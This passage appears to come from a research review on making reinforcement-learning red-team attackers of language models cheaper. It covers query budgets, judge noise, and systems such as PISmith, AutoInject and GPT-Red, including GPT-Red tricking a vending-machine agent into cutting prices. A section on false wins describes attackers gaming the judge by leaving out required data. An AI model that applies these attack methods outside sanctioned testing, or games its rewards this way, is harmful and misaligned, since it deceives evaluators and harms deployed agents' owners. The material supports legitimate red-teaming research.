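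Sending each attack n times and averaging the rewards gives a variance of

V_a + V_t/n.

Repeated trials of the same prompt reduce only the variance due to luck in those trials, not the variance between prompts. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same split for benchmark scores, where repeated answers to a question reduce the variance within questions but not between them.

Repeated replies use up budget that could pay for new attacks. Let c_a be the cost of writing an attack and c_t the cost of one scored reply. A budget C then pays for C/(c_a + n c_t) attacks, and the variance of their average reward is

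(V_a + V_t/n)(c_a + n c_t)/C.

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on n, which are n V_a c_t and V_t c_a/n. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives V_a c_t = V_t c_a/n², so the best number of replies is

n = √(c_a V_t / (c_t V_a)).

The same n is best for the gradient if the size of an attack's score is unrelated to its reward and the baseline is close to the mean. With the variances above and equal costs, n = √4 = 2. If a judged reply costs ten times as much as an attack, the formula gives 0.63, and the best whole number is 1. The table gives the variance at a fixed budget, relative to one reply per attack.

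| Replies per attack | Equal costs | Replies ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 2.21 |

Even at the best n, the saving in this example is only 10%. An evaluator who pays for queries but runs the attacker almost for free should send each attack once and use the remaining queries on new attacks. The same probably applies to the bank's loop, since each reply needs both the application and a large hosted judge. On a related task, checking attacks for personal data, Opus took a median of 3.6 seconds per case.

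An evaluator can estimate the two variances with a small pilot, for example by sending 50 attacks four times each. The variance across each attack's four results, averaged over the 50 attacks, estimates V_t. The variance of the 50 attack means, minus V_t/4, estimates V_a.

The ratio of V_a to V_t also indicates how hard learning will be. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a related problem in which one model writes system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chatbot, and a frozen model answers questions under them. The measurement used 16 system prompts and 128 answers per question under each. On a test of instruction-following, reward varied more between system prompts than between answers under the same prompt, and reinforcement learning steadily improved the prompts. On competition mathematics, reward varied more between answers, and it stayed flat during training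 whether each question was answered once or twice.

Gao and colleagues also found that averaging over more questions can weaken the signal. A system prompt that helps with one maths problem may hurt on another, so the prompts' averages move closer together. Training on a single problem worked better when the system prompts differed more on it. Someone searching for one attack that works on many requests could face the same difficulty, and more replies per request wouldn't solve it.

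### Using an average instead of a sample

When the average can be computed, there is no need to sample. Rao-Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity with its mean given what is already known. This keeps the overall average the same and removes the variance within each case, so by the law of total variance, the total can't rise. Averaging n replies approximates this but leaves a variance of V_t/n.

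If a yes-or-no judge answers "violation" with probability 0.7, a sampled verdict has a variance of 0.21. Using 0.7 as the reward removes that variance without another call, provided the judge's token probabilities are available. The variance from the target's random reply remains, because averaging it out exactly would require a sum over every possible reply.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for models that reason before they answer. Its estimator replaces the 0 or 1 reward for a sampled answer with the probability of the correct answer given the reasoning, and uses a leave-one-out baseline. The variance of its gradient can't be higher than with sampled answers. The reasoning is still random, as it would be for a judge that writes out its reasons before the verdict.

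Averaging over the attacker's next token is harder, because each alternative token would need its own completed attack and its own query. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, average over the next token while training a small model to imitate a larger one, and prove that this can't increase the variance of the immediate-reward term at any one token. It is practical in their setting because one pass through the larger model scores the whole vocabulary, often 50,000 to 150,000 tokens.

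The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are exceptions, since they depend only on next-token probabilities the software already computes. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging helps with such quantities in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. They took 20 checkpoints from one training run of a GPT-2 model that writes positive film reviews and estimated the gradients of seven quantities, including entropy and KL divergence, from 512 prompts with 20 responses each.

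The variance fell in all 135 comparisons, to between 0.11 and 0.98 times that of ordinary sampling. A ratio of 0.11 is equivalent to taking about nine times as many samples, and 0.98 to taking 2% more. For the KL gradient, the ratio was 0.35 early in training and 0.92 at the end, when the model had moved further from its starting point. These measurements come from a single run outside red teaming, and none of the seven quantities is a judge's reward. They suggest that an attacker's KL penalty could be made less noisy with almost no extra computation, but they don't show how much faster the attacker would learn.

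Averaging each token's term separately doesn't always lower the variance, because the sampled terms may cancel. Re and colleagues give an example with two-token texts in which the two log-ratios always sum to log 2, so the sampled estimate has no variance. Replacing the first log-ratio with its mean removes the cancellation and raises the variance to 0.30. When they estimated the KL divergence itself across eight model configurations, averaging increased the variance for 1.5% of prompts. Using the difference between the sampled and averaged estimates as a control variate with a fitted coefficient removed the increase for about two thirds of those prompts.

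### A cheap judge as a control variate

The bank's researchers compared Opus with three faster or cheaper judges as possible replacements. Replacing Opus would change the reward the attacker learns from, but using one of these judges as a control variate would reduce noise while keeping Opus's scores as the reward. Liu and colleagues neither propose nor test this, so what follows is an illustration based on their figures.

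Let f be Opus's reward and h the cheap judge's reward for the same reply, both after subtracting a baseline. The program collects N replies that both judges score, and M further replies, to fresh attacks on the same goals, that only the cheap judge scores. The gradient estimate is

g = (1/N) Σ (f_i − βh_i) s_i + (β/M) Σ h_j s_j,

where i runs over the N attacks, j over the M further ones, and s is the score of each attack. The two terms with β have opposite averages, so the estimate has the same average as one based on Opus alone, for any fixed β. The extra replies are necessary because nobody knows the average of h s in advance.

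If the size of s is unrelated to the rewards, and neglecting terms in the squared gradient, the best β multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ² M/(N + M),

where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' rewards. With endless extra replies, this approaches the 1 − ρ² of an ordinary control variate.

The bank's study does not report ρ, but for "break" or "no break" verdicts, ρ can be calculated from the published agreement, precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of a cheap judge's "break" verdicts that match Opus's, and recall is the fraction of Opus's "break" verdicts that the cheap judge matches. Jev is a commercial model built to make such decisions, Laya is an open model with 421 million parameters, and CLM-8B is a larger open model.

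| Cheap judge | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Recall | Implied ρ | Variance left, M = 3N | Variance left, endless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, trained on Opus's verdicts | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% | 0.77 | 55% | 40% |
| Jev | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% | 0.66 | 67% | 56% |
| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% | 0.38 | 89% | 86% |
| Laya, before that training | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% | 0.13 | 99% | 98% |

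The agreement figures are hard to compare because the test sets have different proportions of breaks. The published numbers imply that Opus found breaks in about 21% of Laya's test cases, but in 56% to 58% of those for Jev and CLM-8B. In Laya's cases, a judge that always answered "no break" would agree with Opus 79% of the time. Laya's test also holds out individual attacks rather than whole training runs, so Laya may have learned from attacks very similar to its test cases. Its correlation could be lower on attacks from a new run.

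Whether the method helps depends on how the cost divides between generating replies and judging them. Suppose that an attack and its reply together cost 1 unit, Opus costs 10 and the cheap judge is free. With the trained Laya and three extra replies for each one that Opus scores, the variance at a fixed budget falls by 30%. If instead the attack and reply cost 10 and Opus costs 1, each extra reply costs nearly as much as a fully judged one, and no number of extra replies helps. In general, the method helps only if the cost of an extra reply, divided by the cost of a fully judged one, is below ρ². It is therefore a poor choice when the number of queries to the target is the main constraint.

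Robotics researchers already use this kind of estimator, with a simplified simulator in place of the cheap judge (*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2025). *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the estimator to PPO, which may introduce some bias. On the hardest simulated task and the smallest budgets, the adapted method matched ordinary PPO trained on 16 times as much data from the accurate simulator.

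A badly estimated coefficient can make the gradient noisier than using no control variate, so their program sets the coefficient to zero when the evidence for it is weak. In a robot-arm task, the correlation between the real robot and the simulation was only 0.17 for single time steps but about 0.6 for whole episodes. A control variate would leave 97% of the variance in the first case and 64% in the second. A red-teamer would have to measure the correlation on the quantity that enters the gradient, which for the bank is a graded reward, not a yes-or-no verdict.

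### False wins

All these methods estimate the judge's average score, but that average can itself be wrong. In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker must write a text that contains a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, and that a detector fails to flag. If the attacker leaves the data out, the detector has nothing to find, and the attack looks like a success unless something checks that the data is there.

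For this check, the live reward uses a direct text match, which can reject a number that is disguised but still recoverable. Liu and colleagues compared other checkers on 800 of the attacker's texts. An older language-model checker reported the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was absent, and missed it in 11% of the cases where it was present. Jev's error rates were 2.5% and 3%.

These errors determine when cheating earns more reward than an honest attack. Suppose the detector never flags a text without the data. With the older checker, leaving the data out earns an average reward of 0.135, while an honest attack that evades the detector with probability e earns 0.89e, so cheating is the better strategy whenever e is below 15%. With Jev, the limit is 2.6%. Both limits could rise during training, because the attacker would learn which omissions the checker misses.

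The judge of the replies also scores some failed attacks as successes. Liu and colleagues found 274 replies that Opus had scored as breaks although its written reasons described some other misbehaviour. For example, a reply might disclose personal data when the goal was to break an unrelated policy. One of the researchers read all 274 and confirmed that each attack had missed its goal. The team had picked these cases because they looked suspicious, so the count doesn't show how often Opus makes this mistake.

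Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false wins, or 81%. It also rejected about a third of all the breaks that Opus credited in the general comparison, so it may have caught some of the false wins just because it is strict. The study doesn't report testing Laya on the false wins. Laya learned from Opus's verdicts and may have learned the same mistakes. Those shared mistakes would make Laya a better control variate because they raise its agreement with Opus, but they would also make it less able to catch Opus's errors.

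Asking the same judge again does little to correct its consistent leaning. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 replies from four chatbots for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Randomness between repeated calls was large for single replies but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. For an attacker trained against a single judge, that judge's leaning is a bias. A panel of different judges can reduce it, though Messing notes that only outside evidence, such as human labels, can show which judge is right.

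When the reward is biased, estimating it more precisely can make the attacker more likely to prefer the worse tactic. Suppose tactic A breaks the intended policy 20% of the time and is never wrongly credited with a success. Tactic B breaks it 5% of the time, but the judge credits it for something unrelated on another 30% of attempts. The average judged success rate is then 20% for A and 35% for B. With 12 scored replies for each tactic, B scores higher about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 replies for each, the attacker would prefer B about 99% of the time.

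## What fewer samples save: queries, compute and the cost of an attack

Training an attacker takes queries to the target, calls to the judge and the attacker's own computing time. Suppose training makes S updates, and for each update the attacker writes K attacks on each of M tasks and collects n replies to each attack. The number of queries is then

Q = S M K n.

If the judge scores every reply once, there are also Q judge calls. Let c_a be the cost of writing one attack and learning from it, c_q the cost of a query and c_j the cost of a verdict. The whole training run costs

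C = S M K (c_a + n(c_q + c_j)).

PISmith, which Yin and colleagues built to attack strong prompt-injection defences, made ten passes over 100 tasks. In each pass it tried 15 attacks per task and received one reply to each, for a total of 15,000 queries.

Whether queries or computation limit an attack more depends on the target. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues use AutoInject to train a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker on a single graphics card. Making 260 queries takes about an hour and a half, or 21 seconds per query, and most of that time is spent waiting for a commercial model to answer. When queries are this slow, extra computation that saves queries also saves time.

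The methods in the earlier sections save different things:

| Method | Target queries | Judge calls | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better baseline from the same rewards | fewer | fewer | less |
| Critic | fewer | fewer | fewer attacks, but a second model to train |
| Several updates from each batch | fewer | fewer | more per attack |
| Several replies per attack | usually more | usually more | less |
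| Cheap judge as a control variate | more | fewer to the expensive judge | more |

The entries assume that the method works as intended. For example, a leave-one-out baseline with four attacks per task and a 1% success rate adds noise and saves nothing.

### Does half the variance mean half the queries?

The variance of an average over N attacks falls as 1/N, so halving the variance of a single attack's estimate halves the number of attacks needed for a given precision. If each attack gets one reply, this also halves the number of queries and judge calls.

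This compares gradients of equal precision, but an evaluator cares about how many queries the whole training run takes. Let ρ be the variance of a single-attack estimate divided by the squared gradient, which is about 100 for an attacker with a 1% success rate. The standard guarantee for one update promises progress proportional to 1/(1 + ρ/N). The number of updates needed is then roughly proportional to 1 + ρ/N, and the number of queries to N times that, which is

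N + ρ.

With batches of 240 attacks and ρ = 100, the sum is 340. Halving ρ reduces the sum by only 15%, to 290, because large batches had already averaged out most of the noise. To save half the queries, the evaluator must also halve the batch to 120, which reduces the sum to 170.

Variance reduction may not save any queries if the aim is only to find a first success. An untrained attacker that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 queries on average, whichever estimator it uses, because it learns almost nothing from rewards that are all zero. If learning from later successes takes another 4,000 queries, halving the variance at best halves those 4,000, which reduces the total from 5,000 to 3,000.

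AutoInject shows how much the savings depend on the target. It trains a fresh attacker for each pair of a user's task and an injected instruction, and stops as soon as an attack succeeds without disrupting the user's task. Chen and colleagues compared it with an untrained version of the same attacker, which kept its best attempt. On 144 banking tasks, the untrained attacker succeeded 91% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano and the full method 98%. A more precise gradient could save few queries on tasks that the attacker can solve without training. Against the more robust GPT-5-nano, the rates were 17% and 37%, so training mattered much more.

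Part of that gain came from AutoInject's comparison-based reward, in which a second model judges whether each attack looks more promising than the best one so far. The success rate against GPT-5-nano was 25% with training alone and 19% with the comparison alone. Together they added about 19 percentage points, roughly twice the sum of their separate effects. This fits the idea that a gradient is useful only when the rewards differ.

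### Image classifiers, where researchers counted the queries

Researchers measured the link between gradient estimates and queries more directly in attacks on image classifiers. These attacks change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can see only the classifier's output has to use queries to estimate how each pixel affects it. Estimating a single gradient of Inception-v3, a standard classifier at the time, by changing one pixel value at a time would take more than 268,000 queries.

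*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES) instead. Let F(x) be the classifier's score for the label the attacker wants. NES adds random noise σδ to the image x, where δ has a standard normal distribution, and averages

F(x + σδ) δ/σ.

This is a score-function gradient. The policy is a normal distribution centred on x, the sampled image is the action, and δ/σ is the score.

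The method also uses antithetic sampling, which means that it draws noise in opposite pairs, δ and −δ. Each pair gives the estimate

(F(x + σδ) − F(x − σδ)) δ/(2σ).

Suppose the image has one pixel, F is 0.5 at the current image and rises by 2 per unit of change, and σ is 0.01. A single unpaired estimate is 50δ + 2δ². Its mean is 2, the true gradient, but its variance is 2,508, nearly all of it from 50δ. The average of two such estimates has a variance of 1,254. A pair also takes two queries, but 50δ cancels, leaving 2δ² with a variance of 8.

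That is a 157-fold reduction, but a baseline would have done better here. Subtracting 0.5 from F also removes 50δ, and it leaves a variance of 8 per query rather than per pair. Pairing does better when F curves sharply, because it also cancels the part of the curvature that is the same in both directions. Pairing has no obvious equivalent for text, since no message is exactly opposite to a given attack.

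*Prior Convictions* (2018) reduced the number of queries further by using what the attacker already knows. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and the gradient changes little from one step to the next, so each estimate can start from earlier ones. On ImageNet pictures, with at most 10,000 queries for each, the method used about half as many queries as NES and succeeded on more images.

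The averages include only successful attacks, so a method that fails on the hard images looks more efficient than it is. On images where NES had succeeded, the new method was 2.5 times as query-efficient when the attack limited how much any one pixel could change, and five times as efficient when it limited the overall size of the change.

Better gradient estimates saved queries in these experiments, but the classifier returned a graded score, so every query gave some information about which direction to move in. An attacker that receives only refusals has much less information for estimating a gradient, so red-teamers can't assume they would save as many queries.

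### Training once or searching every time

An evaluator can also skip training and search for an attack on each task separately. Suppose training costs T queries and each later task takes q queries, while a fresh search takes s queries per task. After m tasks, the totals are T + mq and ms, so training costs less once

m > T/(s − q).

If training takes 50,000 queries, each later attack takes 10 and a search takes 100, training uses fewer total queries than searching after about 556 tasks. This threshold is proportional to the number of training queries, T, so an estimator that halved T would lower it to about 278.

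Yin and colleagues published the figures needed for a comparison, having tested attackers on 1,700 cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B. PAIR, TAP and a strategy-based attack each started a new search for every case, using a language model to rewrite failed attacks. The trained attackers wrote ten attacks per case. The last two columns are estimates based on each benchmark's success rate, assuming that the four larger benchmarks are the question-answering ones.

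| Method | Training queries | Queries per case | Total queries | Cases broken | Queries per broken case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0 | 48.3 | 82,110 | 225 | 360 |
| PAIR | 0 | 43.8 | 74,460 | 331 | 220 |
| Strategy-based search | 0 | 114.2 | 194,140 | 384 | 510 |
| Standard GRPO | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 251 | 130 |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 10 | 47,000 | 1,286 | 37 |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 1,697 | 19 |

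By the formula above, PISmith's training breaks even after 392 cases compared with TAP, 444 compared with PAIR and 144 compared with the strategy-based search. These thresholds count every case equally, whether or not the attack succeeds. If we count only successful attacks, training breaks even after roughly 30 to 70.

The comparison counts a case as broken if any of a trained attacker's ten attacks works, while each search submits only one final attack, which favours the trained attackers. They would still have the advantage with one attack per case, since PISmith would then need 16,700 queries in total and break about 1,500 cases. The searches also used an untrained model with four billion parameters, and a more capable one might have needed fewer attempts.

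RL-Hammer uses twice as many training queries as PISmith because it also trains against a second, easier target, an open model that the attacker can run itself. Both methods send the same number of queries to the defended model, which is the number to compare if only those queries are scarce.

Standard GRPO and PISmith used the same number of queries, so the number of queries is a poor guide to an attacker's strength unless the training method is also known. PISmith used more than half of its queries on the final test, so halving the training queries would reduce its total by only 23%, from 32,000 to 24,500.

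Training an attacker saves queries overall only if the training transfers to new tasks and the target stays the same for long enough. If a developer changes the target after every 300 tasks and the attacker must then start training again, the attacker in the first example never saves as many queries as the 50,000 used to train it.

### A budget of 260 queries

AutoInject falls between training and search because it updates an attacker's weights but discards them after one task. Its limit of 260 queries allows about 32 groups of eight attacks. That is a small budget for breaking one task, but testing all 949 of AgentDojo's pairs of tasks and injections could take up to 246,740 queries. Against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject failed on about 840 pairs, which would take about 218,000 queries if every failed run used its full budget.

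At equal budgets, learning helped more against the harder target. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with an evolutionary search that used the same attack-writing model, comparison model and 260-query budget. The methods did about equally well against two open models with four billion parameters. Against GPT-5-nano on the banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded 37% of the time and the evolutionary search 14%.

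They also reused AutoInject's attacks on new tasks and compared them with RL-Hammer's. They trained RL-Hammer on 114 banking tasks with a budget of 3,900 queries, and used at most 260 queries to train each AutoInject attack. On eight tasks from different domains, AutoInject's attacks did significantly better against four of five targets. RL-Hammer did better against GPT-5-nano, the model they had used to train both.

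Comparing 260 queries with 3,900 overstates the difference, because AutoInject used attacks from five source tasks and so had a budget of up to 1,300 queries for one random seed. Chen and colleagues chose those five tasks because AutoInject had succeeded on them most often. If that choice required running AutoInject on all 144 banking tasks, the search could have taken up to 37,440 queries, nearly ten times RL-Hammer's whole budget.

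RL-Hammer's budget was also low compared with other work. Wang and colleagues reran RL-Hammer to test their own defence in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, using 310 training cases, eight attacks per case and 20 passes over the data. That is 49,600 attacks, or 99,200 queries to its two targets, so a result after 3,900 queries may greatly understate what RL-Hammer can do.

### GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production GPT-5 models. They call this training run the largest documented one devoted to safety, but they don't report the number of queries or GPU-hours.

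GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained mainly on prompt injection. In each round, it receives the task of another model, the defender, and a place to insert an attack, such as a web page or an email. It can test drafts against the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks give invalid attacks a reward of 0. Training rewards GPT-Red if the defender carries out the injected goal, and rewards the defender if it resists and finishes its original task.

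Wallace and colleagues don't name the gradient estimator. They write only that they "use RL to update the attacker and defender", and they report no baseline, group size, KL penalty or comparison of estimators. GPT-Red therefore shows what a very large training run can achieve, but not how much variance reduction contributed.

Testing drafts changes how queries must be counted, because a single reward can now take many of them. In one published example, GPT-Red wrote a script that sent five versions of a message to the defender five times each. Four versions worked every time, and the other worked only once in five tries. These tests took 25 queries, and the attack GPT-Red then submitted needed one more to earn its reward.

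Such testing saves queries during training only if it improves the final attack enough. Suppose it raises the success rate from 1% to 20%. With the average reward as a baseline, and under the earlier assumptions about the size of the score, the relative variance falls from 99 to 4. If each reward now takes 26 queries instead of one, equal relative precision takes about 104 queries instead of 99. The higher success rate almost offsets the extra queries, and the attacker makes far fewer updates from useless attempts. If the improvement were smaller, testing would be a poor way to save queries, although it might still produce better attacks.

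Wallace and colleagues isolated the value of testing by using an attacker whose weights didn't change. One version made N independent attempts, while the other used the same number of queries in sequence and could revise each attack after seeing how the defender responded. A task counted as broken if any attempt worked. Revising attacks gave a higher success rate, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

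The lead can grow when an attacker learns from its failures. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 33% of the time. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by half a percentage point, the figure is 76%. This saving is separate from variance reduction because it involves no gradient. An attacker that rereads its earlier attempts also needs more computation per query.

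Training added to this advantage. With the same tools and the same number of test calls, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, and it tended to make more calls. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. As with AutoInject, training helped most where an untrained model seldom succeeds.

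OpenAI can spread the cost of GPT-Red over many targets and uses. GPT-Red trained against a range of defenders, which was probably worthwhile because, in early experiments, attackers trained against one fixed defender did worse against others and tended to repeat the same tactics. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker for each production model since GPT-5.2. The break-even formula leaves out the value the attacks have as training data after the test is over.

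GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues didn't test an otherwise identical GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the comparison between models can't isolate the effect of those attacks.

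### What a defender should report

The figure of under 4% was measured with GPT-Red as the attacker, which could query GPT-5.6 during the test but had trained against past models only up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might do better. Repeated attempts would also raise the chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56% of the time, although in practice some scenarios may be much harder to break than others.

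Wang and colleagues report a more useful result, RL-Hammer's success rate after every pass over its training data. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the rate averaged 62.1% over the last five passes and peaked at 69.5% after the last one. The attacker was probably still improving, so 69.5% is best read as the result of 20 passes, not as the highest rate possible against this defence. Wen and colleagues had reached 98% against the same defence with their own settings. Against Wang and colleagues' defended Llama model, the rate peaked at 26.5% after 13 passes and ended at 17.5%. This is better evidence of a plateau, though a different attacker could still do better.

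A robustness figure should come with the attacker's training method, the number of queries it made in training and in the test, the number of attempts it had per task, and what it could see of the target's response. The training method matters because a new estimator that needs half as many samples may let an attacker achieve with 7,500 queries what an older result reported for 15,000.

Developers sometimes limit queries to make attacks harder. With a limit of 100 queries per account per day, PISmith's training would take 150 days on one account, or one day on 150 accounts. Halving the number of samples would reduce this to 75 days on one account, or one day on 75 accounts. The same limit would slow an honest outside evaluator just as much, unless the developer grants an exception.

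Such a limit doesn't stop an attacker from training elsewhere. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten small sets of added weights, one for each style of attack, without querying the target. A safety classifier rewarded each prompt for being unsafe, and the update subtracted the group's mean reward. A better baseline would save classifier calls and computing time, but no target queries. The reward is a crude substitute for success, since a blunt harmful request can earn it without getting any model to comply. Yet when the attacker had 20 queries per request to find which style worked, it succeeded on up to 83.5% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 5.5% for TAP.

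In a similar example, GPT-Red attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of the agent, and it tried many messages in the simulation before it attacked the real one. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. A limit on queries to the real agent would have made little difference, because GPT-Red had done its searching in the simulation.
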